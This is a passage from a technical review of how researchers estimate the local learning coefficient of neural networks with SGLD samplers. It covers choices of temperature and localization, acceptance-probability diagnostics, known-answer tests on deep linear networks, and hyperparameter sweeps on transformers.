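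Watanabe tested the two-temperature version on linear networks with six inputs, six outputs and one hidden layer, fitted to data from a network of rank 3. Over 100 datasets of 500 examples, the average estimates were within 0.1 of the exact values for hidden widths 1 to 3, but too low by 0.31, 0.26 and 0.47 at widths 4, 5 and 6. The multiplicity correction predicts a shortfall of about 0.27 at widths 4 and 6, where q = 2, and none at width 5, so other small terms also contribute.

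Later versions fit a line through more than two temperatures. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) replaces the line with a quadratic curve in 1/β and takes its slope at β = 1/log n, which lets the effective coefficient change with temperature. It also notes that the slope at one temperature equals β² times the variance of the total loss. A single chain would then be enough, but only if the losses are computed on the full dataset, because minibatch noise inflates the variance.

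None of this applies exactly to the local posterior. In a quadratic direction, the ordinary estimator scales the direction's contribution by the fraction of the total curvature that comes from the loss. The slope method scales it by the square of that fraction, so the localization term biases it more. In the three-weight example with nβ = 100 and γ = 1, the slope method would give 0.615, compared with 0.745 from the ordinary estimator.

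### Why practitioners sample hotter

Some researchers do follow the rule. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, used β = 1/log n throughout, including on linear networks of 100 million weights. They also compared SGLD with a full-gradient sampler on a small nonlinear network and found almost identical estimates. Both samplers ran at the same β, so the agreement supports SGLD but not the choice of temperature. (Their printed estimator divides by β where it should multiply. Anyone who copied it with a million examples would be out by a factor of 191.)

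Work on transformers usually uses a much higher temperature than the 1/log n rule gives. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses nβ = 30 for the Pythia family of open language models, and *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) reports nβ = 10 for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Hoogland and colleagues' m/log m rule also gives values of nβ far below n/log n.

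The main reason is the cost of sampling at large nβ. The stability limit forces ε down as nβ rises. Suppose a user keeps the effective learning rate εnβ/2 at 0.001 and moves from nβ = 30 to nβ = 72,000:

- The step size falls from 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁸. The injected noise per step becomes 49 times smaller while the gradient term stays the same size, so the chain behaves more like ordinary training.
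- Minibatch noise takes over. With a batch of 32 and single-example gradients of variance 1, its variance rises from 0.05% of the injected noise to 113%. Bringing it down to 5% would take a batch of about 720.
- Shallower directions start to count, and these settle slowly. With γ = 1, a direction of curvature γ/(nβ), which contributes half its full amount, settles in about 7,500 steps at the hotter setting and 18 million at the colder one.

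A large nβ also magnifies the error when w* is not a minimum. If the chain reaches weights whose loss is 0.01 lower than at w*, that difference contributes −0.3 to the estimate at nβ = 30 and about −720 at nβ = 72,000.

The table compares these savings with their drawback, the mean excess loss at which the chain samples. Its values assume an LLC estimate of 100 and a steepest curvature of 100, and the largest stable step is calculated without the spring.

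| Choice | nβ | Mean excess loss | Largest stable ε, plain SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| n/log n, a million examples | 72,382 | 0.0014 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| m/log m, batch of 1,024 | 148 | 0.68 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Urdshals and colleagues | 30 | 3.3 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Chen and Murfet | 10 | 10 | 4 × 10⁻³ |

For a language model, 3.3 is a very large increase in loss per token, since guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a total loss of only 10.8. Urdshals and colleagues report estimates in the hundreds at nβ = 30, so their chains average at least 3.3 in excess loss. The sampled networks have lost much of what the trained network learned, and theory gives no reason to expect the small-tolerance volume law to hold at such high loss. The estimates may still rank checkpoints usefully, but they are hard to interpret as exponents at w*.

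The m/log m rule is a compromise that no theorem justifies. It sets nβ to the value that Watanabe's rule would give for a dataset of m examples, although the chain draws its batches from all n. Since m stays fixed, nβ doesn't grow with the dataset and the asymptotic argument doesn't apply. The rule also makes the target distribution depend on the batch size, which is a sampler setting. Halving the batch from 1,024 to 512 to save memory lowers nβ from 148 to 82, which changes the target distribution as well as the gradient noise. It is safer to choose nβ once, then vary the batch size separately.

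Urdshals and colleagues say they depart from the rule because 1/log n is "too small for stable estimation" in their settings, but their β is far smaller than 1/log n. Their nβ is 30, while the rule's nβ, n/log n, is greater than 30 for any dataset of more than about 150 examples. The rule therefore makes the temperature, 1/β, too small. Their wording would be correct only if n meant their batch size of 32, for which n/log n is 9.2. That reading is unlikely because they cite Watanabe for the rule, and his n is the number of training examples.

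### Does the prefactor cancel the temperature?

Urdshals and colleagues also write that any inverse temperature is valid in principle, because multiplying by nβ should cancel its effect, but they acknowledge that SGLD estimates vary with it in practice. Chen and Murfet defend inverse temperatures other than 1/log n by pointing out that Watanabe's theorem allows β₀ to differ from 1.

The theorem justifies less than this suggests. It sets β = β₀/log n and holds β₀ fixed as n grows, so nβ must go to infinity. Keeping nβ at 30 for every n makes β₀ shrink towards zero, which the theorem doesn't allow. At a single n, any β can be written in this form for some β₀, but the theorem doesn't bound the error there.

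The cancellation is exact if the volume follows one power law over the whole range of losses that the chain visits, but a real loss can have different exponents at different loss values. Take a single weight with loss 0.005w² + w⁴. The quadratic term dominates very close to the minimum, so the true LLC is ½, but further out the loss is practically quartic. Without a spring, a perfect sampler would return 0.25 at nβ = 30 and 0.39 at nβ = 72,000, and would approach 0.5 only at much larger nβ. Better sampling cannot remove this dependence on nβ, because it is a property of the target distribution.

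Multiplying the loss by a constant leaves the LLC unchanged, because the LLC is defined in the limit of zero tolerance. The estimate at a finite nβ can still change, because it depends on the shape of the loss up to a height of about λ/(nβ), and rescaling the loss changes which part of the shape falls within that range. This answers a reader's objection to the online essay *Memorization-generalization in practice*, which was that changing the temperature only rescales the loss and so cannot affect the LLC.

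### Temperature as a resolution dial

Chen and Murfet connect this dependence to the patterns in a language model's data. They arrange the probability of each continuation after each context in a matrix, then use singular value decomposition to break the matrix into simple patterns, called modes, ranked by size. Two tokens that only occur together form a mode whose size is the square root of the pair's probability, so rare pairs give small modes. Dropping every mode beyond some cutoff leaves an "effective" data distribution with its own loss.

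Their main theorem compares the LLC estimate under the real data with the estimate under the simplified data. It assumes that within the region the chains visit, the two losses differ by less than B and their gradients by less than A. Chen and Murfet then imagine two chains with the same starting point and the same injected noise, one for each loss. If the spring pulls the chains together faster than the loss can drive them apart, they stay close. With a constant step size, and leaving out terms that become small for large samples, the two estimates differ by at most

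nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB.

Q bounds the slope of the loss, and M bounds how fast its gradient changes, which is roughly the largest curvature. With nβ = 10, γ = 300, Q = 10 and M = 20, the bound is 10A + 20B, which stays below 1 if, for example, A is under 0.05 and B is under 0.025.

Both terms grow with nβ, so a chain with higher β needs smaller A and B for the same guarantee, and the simplified distribution must keep more modes. Chen and Murfet conclude that the inverse temperature controls the resolution of the estimate, with rarer word pairs beginning to affect it as β rises. They also suggest that when w* is not a minimum of the population loss, estimates can still look stable because w* may be close to a minimum of the effective loss, which contains only the patterns learned so far.

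The theorem gives an upper bound, which can show that an estimate is insensitive to fine patterns at low nβ but not that it becomes sensitive to them as nβ rises. The second claim rests on interpretation.

A more serious limitation is that the proof requires nβM < γ, which makes the spring stiffer than the loss in every direction. By the formula for a quadratic loss, each direction then contributes less than half of its proper amount, so the theorem applies only where localization already biases the estimate heavily. M must be below 30 at Chen and Murfet's own Pythia settings and below 10 at those of Urdshals and colleagues, who use the same γ with nβ = 30. For comparison, Chen and Murfet cite a largest curvature of about 150 for a small trained image network, and they found no measurements for large transformers. For the smaller linear networks of Lau and colleagues, who use the 1/log n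 rule with γ = 1, M would have to be below about 0.0001.

The theorem covers smooth parametric sequence models whose predicted probabilities stay away from zero. It also requires large minibatches, which Chen and Murfet acknowledge as a weakness. They argue that A and B are plausibly small but do not measure them for any network. In their experiments, they look for modes in the Pile, a large text collection. One mode links contexts such as "in response" and "in order" to the next word "to", and another predicts closing brackets. These results show that modes can correspond to recognisable patterns in text. However, none of the experiments estimates an LLC at different temperatures, so they do not test how temperature affects the estimate.

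*Memorization-generalization in practice* recommends sweeping the temperature on a logarithmic scale and plotting the learning coefficient. For simple networks, it predicts flat stretches separated by jumps, each marking the temperature at which noise destroys another group of the network's internal mechanisms. The essay reports no measurements. Anyone running the sweep on the local posterior would have to rule out the localization term as the cause of this pattern. At fixed γ, the curvature cutoff γ/(nβ) moves with the temperature, so a quadratic bowl with a gap in its curvatures would produce the same flat stretches and jumps.

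## Tests on models whose answer is known

Researchers have tested the complete estimation procedure on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinearities. Such a network computes the same function as a single matrix, but its loss is highly degenerate as a function of the separate weights. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient of these networks, so researchers can compare an estimate with the true value even in a network with millions of weights.

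### The formula

Let the layers have widths H_0 (the input) to H_M (the output), and let r be the rank of the product of all the matrices. The surplus width of layer j is Δ_j = H_j − r.

1. Take the two smallest surpluses. Keep adding the next smallest as long as the sum S of those chosen is at least ℓ times the next one, where ℓ is one less than the number chosen so far.
2. Let P be the sum of the products of all pairs of chosen surpluses, and let a = S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1).
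3. The learning coefficient is λ = ½[r(H_0 + H_M) − r²] + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) − (ℓ − 1)S²/(4ℓ) + ½P.

This gives ½ for two layers of width 1 and a target of zero, the same value as for the loss w₁²w₂² used earlier to test regression over temperatures. It gives 4,531.5 for four layers of width 100 and a product of rank 50. That network has 40,000 weights, so a non-degenerate model of the same size would have a coefficient of 20,000.

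(One version of *From Global to Local* prints the stopping condition with the largest remaining surplus where the smallest belongs. With r = 0 and surpluses of 3, 3, 4 and 20, that condition allows both 4.5 and the correct answer, 4.)

The formula gives the global learning coefficient, which is the lowest LLC among all the weights that compute the target function. Other weights that compute it can have a higher LLC. For two 2 × 2 matrices whose product should be zero, the formula gives 1.5. But if one matrix is zero and the other is invertible, the loss is quadratic in the four entries of the zero matrix and flat in the other four, so the LLC there is 2. A perfect estimate at that point would therefore look 33% too high when compared with the formula.

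### Random networks up to 100 million weights

Lau and colleagues generated random linear networks in six size bands. They drew the number of layers and each width at random, then gave each weight matrix a 50% chance of having its rank reduced to a random value. The inputs were uniform between −10 and 10, and the outputs were exactly those of the true network. Every chain used γ = 1, β = 1/log n and batches of 500, and only the last 10% of its steps counted towards the estimate. They tuned the step size and the number of steps once per band. The last column of the table is the factor that multiplies the loss gradient, calculated from the other settings.

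| Weights | Layers | Widths | ε | Steps | n | Experiments | εnβ/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 99 | 0.0022 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 100 | 0.0022 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 100 | 0.0036 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 99 | 0.0018 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 93 | 0.0007 |
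| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 54 | 0.0007 |

The estimates followed the known coefficients in all six bands. Lau and colleagues plot the relative errors but give no average error for any band, so the result is better evidence of agreement over several orders of magnitude than of accuracy to a few percent. They also saw no loss of accuracy when they repeated the test at weights found by 50,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent, which matters because the true minimum is unknown in practice.

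This is the most encouraging result available for anyone who has to change ε between models. The step size fell 25-fold from the smallest band to the largest, and the estimates still matched values that don't depend on ε. The retuning mostly offset the growth of nβ, since εnβ/2 fell only threefold.

The table omits runs whose chains diverged. It covers 545 experiments, while the paper's statement of computing resources gives 600, including failures. If Lau and colleagues started 100 experiments in each band, 46 of the 100 in the band with the largest networks failed. The good agreement in that band would then apply only to the networks on which the chosen step size worked.

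Failures like these can happen even with careful tuning. *From Global to Local* proves that the loss of a linear network with M layers is a polynomial of degree 2M in the weights. With more than one layer, its gradient grows faster than linearly far from the minimum, and by a known theorem, a fixed-step Langevin sampler diverges on such a loss. The chains in these experiments can give good estimates because they are short and stay near w*.

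The set-up also made the problem easier than it would be for a language model. The outputs had no noise, so the loss at the true weights was exactly zero, and a chain starting there could never reach a lower loss. Each example's gradient was also zero there, which removed much of the minibatch noise.

Anyone repeating the experiment should draw the initial weights with a variance of about one over the layer width. The paper gives a variance of 1, but with five layers of width 100 that would produce curvatures around three billion. The listed settings are stable only for curvatures up to about 920.

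### The acceptance probability as a check on step size

Lau and colleagues recommend choosing ε with a diagnostic from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA is an older sampler that proposes the same kind of step as SGLD, using the full gradient, and then randomly accepts or rejects it to correct for numerical errors. SGLD accepts every step, but the user can still calculate the probability that MALA would have accepted it. A low probability means the step was too large.

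For a step from w to w′, the acceptance probability is

A = min(1, π(w′) q(w | w′) / [π(w) q(w′ | w)]).

Here π is the density of the target, and q(w′ | w) is the density with which the sampler moves from w to w′. For SGLD as defined in this report, up to constants,

log π(w) = −nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²,

log q(w′ | w) = −‖w′ − w − (ε/2)∇log π(w)‖² / (2ε).

Lau and colleagues suggest calculating A on about one step in twenty and tuning ε until the average is between 0.9 and 0.95.

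On a quadratic loss, each axis adds (εa²/8)(x² − x′²) to the logarithm of the ratio in A, where a is the axis's total stiffness and x and x′ are the displacements along it before and after the step. This term is typically about (εa)^(3/2)/4 in size, so larger steps lower acceptance. If average acceptance is below 0.9, ε should go down, and if it is above 0.95, ε can go up to save steps. This reverses the preprint's advice. The wording of the conference version, which Lau and colleagues published in May 2025, is worth checking against this rule.

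How strict a target of 0.9 is depends on how many directions are stiff, because their terms add up. The table assumes equally stiff directions and full gradients. It gives the largest εa that the target allows and the resulting overestimate from the finite step.

| Stiff directions | εa at 0.90 | Overestimate | εa at 0.95 | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 45% | 0.75 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 2.9% | 0.067 | 1.7% |
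| 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.3% | 0.0067 | 0.2% |

A single stiff direction can pass the diagnostic while contributing almost 50% more than it should, but that adds only about 0.2 to the whole estimate. When there are enough stiff directions to matter, the diagnostic keeps the bias small. However, the allowed step shrinks with the cube root of the number of stiff directions, even if no direction gets steeper, which is one reason larger networks need smaller steps.

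It also explains why one step size works poorly across a whole band. The band labelled 100 million includes networks ranging from two layers of width 500 (half a million weights) to 40 layers of width 3,000 (360 million). If the number of stiff directions grew in proportion to the number of weights, the best ε would vary about ninefold within the band. Lau and colleagues found a wide spread of average acceptance probabilities within their bands, with a tail of low values that they connect with unstable chains and possibly poor estimates. They point out that differences in local geometry, both between networks and between places in the same network, also contribute.

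The formulas above already include the corrections to the printed ones that the first section mentioned. Without them, the diagnostic would mislead in different ways:

- **Step convention.** If the user puts the SGLD step size into the printed q without halving it, the thousand-direction example shows 0.83 when the correct value is 0.90. The user would then choose an ε that is too small, which wastes time but does no other harm.
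- **Sign and ratio.** The preprint also turns the ratio of the two π values upside down, which cancels the missing minus sign there, but the wrong sign remains in the drift inside q. In the same example, the average would then stay close to one half, whatever the user did to ε within a practical range.
- **Localization.** Without the spring term, a direction in which the loss is flat would always pass, even with εγ above 4, where the spring alone makes the chain diverge.

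However, a good acceptance probability doesn't guarantee a good estimate. A chain that stops long before it has settled can have an average acceptance probability near 1, and the diagnostic doesn't test whether γ and nβ were sensible.

Where no exact answer exists, a MALA run can serve as a reference. Lau and colleagues did this on a small nonlinear network and found that SGLD agreed closely with MALA for every dataset size from 100 to 100,000. Furman and Lau also found close agreement between the two.

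### Plain and preconditioned SGLD

Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland turned the linear-network test into a benchmark for samplers in *From Global to Local*. They kept most of the earlier settings: γ = 1, β = 1/log n, a million examples, batches of 500, and 50,000 steps with the first 90% thrown away. For each of four size classes, from 100,000 to 100 million weights, they generated 100 problems and ran one chain on each. They then repeated this over a range of step sizes with five samplers:

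- plain SGLD;
- RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which divides each weight's step size by the root of a running average of its squared gradients;
- an Adam-like version, which also replaces the current gradient with a running average;
- SGHMC, which gives the weights momentum and friction;
- SGNHT, which adjusts the friction as it runs.

The tests measured the relative error (λ̂ − λ)/λ, its spread across networks, and the share of runs that ended in numerical failure. They also measured an order-preservation rate, which is the share of network pairs that the estimates ranked correctly.

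Every sampler had some step size at which the average error was close to zero, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs failed at those step sizes, which is consistent with the missing experiments in Lau and colleagues' largest band. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate and ranked the networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes, and their errors varied less from network to network. Their advantage was clearest at 1 million and 10 million weights, smaller at 100 million, and doubtful at 100,000.

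The quadratic model suggests why preconditioning widens the range. Near a well-fitted minimum, the typical gradient along an axis is proportional to the square root of its curvature h, whether it comes from the chain's own movement or from minibatch noise. Plain SGLD relaxes along each axis at a rate proportional to h. Dividing the step by the typical gradient makes that rate proportional to √h. A millionfold spread in curvature then becomes a thousandfold spread in settling times, and far more step sizes are both stable in the steepest direction and fast enough in the shallow ones. (This assumes that the steep directions line up with individual weights, which is only roughly true.)

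Another practical advantage of RMSProp was that its failures were easy to see. Above a certain step size, its estimates jumped to orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum, which is half the number of weights, and its loss traces had large spikes. The Adam version deteriorated gradually, and its traces showed no obvious sign that the step was too large. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore prefer RMSProp, because users can tell when the step size is wrong even if they don't know the true coefficient.

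The estimator printed in an earlier version of the paper subtracts the loss of the first minibatch instead of the loss over the whole dataset, which may have made the comparison noisier. The outputs in this benchmark have noise of variance ¼, so for a network with 275 outputs the loss on one batch of 500 has a standard deviation of about 0.26. Multiplying by nβ = 72,382 gives an error of about 19,000 in the estimate. For a six-layer network of width 275 and rank 50, whose true coefficient is about 27,000, that is about 70% of the true value. For a ten-layer network of width 1,000 and rank 200, the corresponding error would be only about 10%. If the code followed the printed formula, this would help to explain the unclear results for the smallest networks. Computing L_n(w*) over the full dataset avoids the problem.

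### The ranking depends on the kind of minimum

A later version of the benchmark dealt with the difference between the global and local coefficients. Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed "special" weights, at which the LLC equals the global value and Aoyagi's formula applies. They also constructed "generic" weights, which are less degenerate and usually need a different calculation based on the ranks of all the partial products of the matrices. That calculation requires too much computation for large networks, so they could compare the two kinds only on smaller ones.

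Plain SGLD estimated the LLC well at generic weights. At special weights its estimates were too low and more variable, and a larger step mainly caused more numerical failures. The RMSProp and Adam versions instead systematically overestimated the LLC at generic weights, although their estimates varied less there than at special weights. On these smaller networks, the two samplers with momentum performed best overall.

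The weakness of plain SGLD at special weights roughly matches the earlier calculation for a quartic loss. At a special point, the surplus part of every matrix is zero, so the loss is quartic in those directions with two layers and flatter with more. For a loss cw⁴ with c = 33 (the variance of the inputs), the chain would need about 32,000 steps to settle under the settings for the largest band, compared with about 20 for a quadratic direction of curvature 33. A larger ε would reduce the number of steps but make the chain more likely to diverge.

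Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates from the adaptive samplers. One possible cause is that their algorithm leaves out the correction term that an adaptive step size strictly requires, but their experiments do not test this.

They also compared plain and RMSProp SGLD on a small transformer with four attention layers, trained on text from the Pile. They estimated the LLC of one attention head (letting only its weights vary) at a series of checkpoints, with ε = 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003. The RMSProp curves agreed better across step sizes, and the loss traces had fewer spikes. When the step was too large, the RMSProp chains failed outright, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number. The experiment shows that RMSProp is more stable on a transformer, but it can't show that RMSProp is more accurate because the true LLC of the head is unknown.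 The overestimates at generic weights are a reason not to infer accuracy from stability.

There is also a known-answer test for nonlinear networks that doesn't require knowing the LLC itself. In a network whose units output the larger of zero and their input, multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant leaves the function unchanged, so the LLC must stay the same too. Lau and colleagues varied the constant over eight orders of magnitude and found that the estimate stayed constant, within sampling error. They had to precondition the sampler by hand to do so, because the rescaling makes some directions extremely steep. (The printed update leaves the noise unscaled and swaps the factors for the two layers. A correct version scales the noise variance along with the drift, and takes smaller steps in the layer with the smaller weights.)

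### Using a small linear network to narrow the settings

Jin Hwa Lee, Matthew Smith, Maxwell Adam and Jesse Hoogland used a known LLC to help choose the settings for their influence measurements in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. The test model was a linear network with 8 inputs, 50 hidden units and 15 outputs, which learned the features of eight animals and plants. Aoyagi's formula gives a coefficient of 60 for the fully trained network, compared with 575 for a non-degenerate model with the same number of weights (1,150).

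They estimated the LLC under many combinations of settings and kept the ranges that matched the known value. Based on the results, they chose RMSProp over plain SGLD and narrowed the range of γ. They also found that two preconditioner settings (the decay rate of the running average and a small constant that prevents division by zero) hardly mattered within a certain range, so they could fix both. The table gives the ranges they swept for the influence measurements.

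| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Step size ε | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻² |
| Inverse temperature | 10 to 10⁴ |
| Localization strength γ | 10⁻² to 10⁶ |
| Chains | 2, 4 or 8 |
| Steps per chain | 200 to 1,000 |
| Decay rate | 0.8 to 0.99 |
| Stability constant | 10⁻⁴ to 1 |

Lee and colleagues chose their final settings by how well the influence estimates correlated with the results of retraining the network without a given example, not by the LLC. Large γ and small ε did best, while the inverse temperature mattered less. The chosen settings included an inverse temperature of 1,000 and the γ of 5,000 mentioned earlier. If the 1,000 is nβ, a direction needs a curvature of at least 5 to contribute half its proper amount to an LLC estimate. Settings that are good for measuring influence can therefore be poor for measuring the LLC, even on the same network.

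Matching a single known value is also a weak test because errors can cancel, as the spring and step-size biases did in the three-weight example. With five or more settings to adjust, many wrong combinations will match that value. A stricter test would use the same settings on several networks with different ranks and depths, since the errors are unlikely to cancel in all of them.

### From linear networks to transformers

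Testing on a linear network is an excellent way to find mistakes in code because the correct value is known. A missing factor of nβ, a reversed sign or a localization term of the wrong strength produces a clear error, whereas on a transformer there would be no known value to check the estimate against. These tests also show what failure looks like for each sampler, and that a short chain can measure a large amount of degeneracy in a model with millions of weights, which existing convergence theory does not guarantee.

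The tuning procedure, for example the acceptance target of 0.9 to 0.95, can carry over to other models, but the tuned numbers don't. The right ε depends on the curvatures of the particular loss, and Lau and colleagues had to retune it even between linear networks of different sizes. They suggest that μ-parameterization, which scales weights and learning rates with width, might reduce the need for retuning.

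Transformers may also be degenerate in ways that linear networks are not. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that their benchmark covers only one class of degenerate models. Their results show that the choice of sampler depends on the kind of minimum, and nobody knows whether a trained transformer is more like a special point or a generic one.

The order-preservation results need similar caution. For the RMSProp and Adam versions, the order became reliable at smaller step sizes than the values did, which is useful if you only want to know whether the LLC rose or fell. But the LLCs within one class differ widely. In the 10-million class, a 20-layer network of width 500 with a product of rank zero has a coefficient of about 66,000, while a full-rank network of width 2,000 has one of 2 million. Ordering such networks is much easier than ordering two neighbouring checkpoints whose LLCs differ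 by 3%.

The largest gap in these tests is that they don't cover the settings behind most reported estimates. The linear networks used the 1/log n rule and γ = 1, while work on transformers typically uses a far smaller nβ and a much larger γ. Running the same linear networks at the transformer settings would fill this gap and take little compute, since a batch of 100 of the largest networks took Hitchcock and Hoogland about seven GPU-hours. The quadratic formula predicts a large shortfall. At nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the values that Urdshals and colleagues used for Pythia, a direction of curvature 33 would contribute 77% of its proper amount, and a direction of curvature 1 only 9%.

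## Sweeps on trained networks whose answer is unknown

No formula gives the LLC of a trained transformer, so researchers choose settings by how the estimates behave. They run the sampler over a grid of settings and look for a region where the chains are stable and the estimate changes little. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which samples the same local posterior to measure a related quantity, describes typical current practice. It sweeps ε, nβ and γ on logarithmic scales at several checkpoints and rejects any combination whose loss traces spike, fail to level off or stay strongly autocorrelated, or whose chains level off at different values. It lists how best to tune these settings as an open question.

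Some researchers check only for numerical stability, which is a weak test. The settings in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* range from ε = 0.00001 to 0.003. Two of its experiments used ε = 0.001 and γ = 1 for 2,000 steps. By the quadratic formulas, that is roughly long enough for the chains to settle in every direction. A third used the same γ and number of steps but ε = 0.00001, so its chains had time to settle only in directions with a total stiffness above about 50. All of these chains could look stable, but the third experiment's estimate would leave out many more directions.

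### The grid sweep and its rules of thumb

Hoogland and colleagues give three rules of thumb in their calibration guide:

- ε should be large enough for the estimate to converge within each chain, but not so large that chains become unstable.
- γ should be as small as possible without letting chains escape to better optima nearby.
- β should be as large as possible, up to 1/log n.

They applied these rules to a grid sweep on a regression transformer at the end of training. They then checked the chosen settings on some earlier checkpoints, because settings that work well at the end of training can make chains diverge at earlier checkpoints. Checking every checkpoint would have taken a lot of compute. A single pass of LLC estimation over all the checkpoints of their two-layer language model took about 200 GPU-hours.

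The axes of the grid were ε and the two drift factors, εnβ/2 and εγ/2. This makes it easy to avoid unstable steps, since the drift factors determine stability. But moving along the ε axis does not test the step size, because doubling ε with both drift factors fixed halves nβ and γ. On a quadratic loss with full gradients, these changes cancel exactly, so the estimate and its step-size error are the same at every ε. Only minibatch noise and departures from a quadratic shape can make them vary. Testing the step size requires varying ε while holding nβ and γ fixed.

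The first rule also allows large errors. Hoogland and colleagues used ε = 0.003 and γ = 300 for their one-layer language model. The localization term alone gives εa = 0.9, so the chain's variance is at least 29% too large in every direction, even though the sampler is well within its stability limit. For their two-layer model, the minimum excess is under 3%.

### Batch size and dataset size

Hoogland and colleagues also varied two settings separately on the regression transformers. In the first test, they varied the size of the dataset from which the sampler draws its batches. Each estimate used eight chains of 2,000 steps, with batches of 1,024, ε = 0.0003 and both drift factors at 0.01. Above a certain dataset size, the estimates hardly changed.

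The quadratic model predicts that threshold. Suppose w* minimises the population loss, the gradient variance equals the curvature, and the spring is negligible. A sampler that uses n′ examples can lower their loss slightly by fitting their peculiarities, so each curved direction contributes ½(1 − nβ/n′) instead of ½. At nβ = 67, the estimate is about 7% too low with 1,000 examples and less than 0.1% too low with 100,000. Keeping the error to 1% takes about 100nβ examples. The test kept nβ fixed, so it does not check the 1/log n rule, under which a larger dataset would also change the target distribution.

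In the second test, batch size had a negligible effect over the range tried. The formula for minibatch noise suggests that the noise was too small to matter. At ε = 0.0003 and nβ = 67, a batch of 1,024 adds about 0.3% to the contribution of a direction with curvature 10, and a batch of 64 adds about 5%. The result doesn't extend to the much larger nβ given by the 1/log n rule.

They ran the batch-size test in two ways, recording the loss either on the batch that supplied the gradient or on a fresh one. Both are unbiased in theory, so comparing them is an easy way to catch a script that records the loss after the update, when the weights have already adapted to the batch.

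### Searching for a plateau

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on different numbers of regression tasks. They wanted to compare the networks' LLCs, so they searched for one group of settings to use across the networks.

1. Take a few training runs and a few checkpoints from each.
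2. Estimate the LLC over a grid of ε and nβ, using 500 burn-in steps and 1,000 draws.
3. For each nβ, plot the estimate against ε and look for a plateau, a range of ε where the estimate stays constant.
4. Among the combinations on a plateau, take the largest nβ, to get as close as possible to n/log n.
5. Then take the largest ε, to keep the chains short.

The selected values were ε = 0.00005, nβ = 30, γ = 0.01 and m = 1,024. The final estimates used eight chains of 4,000 steps, with the first 2,500 discarded. The selected nβ is far below the theoretical value of n/log n, which is about 8 million for the 153.6 million training sequences.

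The plateau criterion has a sound basis. Step sizes that are too small leave the estimate too low, and step sizes that are too large raise it, so a plateau between them suggests that neither error matters.

A plateau can also appear when the chain has settled only in the steep directions. For example, on a quadratic loss with curvatures of 1 and 0.0001, sampled at nβ = 100 and γ = 0.001, a perfect sampler would return 0.95. With the chain length from step 2, the estimate stays between 0.50 and 0.52 for every ε from 0.0001 to 0.001, because the steep direction has settled and the shallow one has barely begun to. At ε = 0.001, the shallow direction needs about 90,000 steps to settle, so longer chains would reveal the problem but a finer sweep over ε would not.

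The final settings of Carroll and colleagues allow this error. At γ = 0.01, the target distribution gives at least half weight to directions with curvature above 0.0003, but in 4,000 steps a chain can settle only in directions with curvature above about 0.17. The spring would shrink a displacement by only 0.1% in that time, so the chain stays near its starting point almost entirely because it is short. Reproducing these estimates therefore requires exactly the same chain length and burn-in, while γ hardly matters.

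Carroll and colleagues checked convergence with several diagnostics, including the Geweke diagnostic, which compares the mean of the first 10% of a chain (after burn-in) with the mean of the last 50%, relative to the statistical noise. Values between −2 and 2 usually suggest that burn-in was long enough, but most of their chains were far outside this range. They judged the diagnostic too sensitive to tiny trends and instead divided the difference between the two means by the overall mean. This relative difference was below 1% at 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% at 22. The exceptions also looked less converged by eye, but they accepted them so that they could use the same settings for every network.

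A small relative difference doesn't rule out a false plateau. In the two-curvature example at ε = 0.001, the difference is only 0.7%, but the estimate is little more than half the correct value. The slow drift would continue for tens of thousands of steps. An extreme Geweke value with a small relative difference may therefore mean that the chain is still drifting slowly. A much longer run can show whether this drift substantially changes the estimate.

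Because the plateau search keeps the number of steps fixed, lowering ε also mixes two effects: it reduces the numerical error and shortens the total sampling time (ε times the number of steps). *Patterning* (2026) avoids this by lowering ε and increasing the number of draws by the same factor, about three, which it describes as sampling the same process at a higher time resolution. This is consistent with the quadratic formulas, in which each direction settles to nearly the same degree at a fixed total time, and only the step-size and minibatch errors change. For its language models, *Patterning* used ε = 0.0003, nβ = 30, γ = 300 and 300 draws. For a network that checks whether parentheses balance, larger steps became unstable, and the paper used ε = 0.000003, nβ = 100, γ = 500 and 5,000 draws.

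### How strongly the estimate depends on localization

These values of γ are 30,000 to 50,000 times the one that Carroll and colleagues used, and the difference matters. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, by Ben Cullen, Sergio Estan-Ruiz, Riva Danait and Jiayi Li, studies grokking, a network's sudden improvement on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training data. When Cullen and colleagues changed only γ and ε in the sampler, their estimates for one two-layer network trained on modular addition varied by orders of magnitude.

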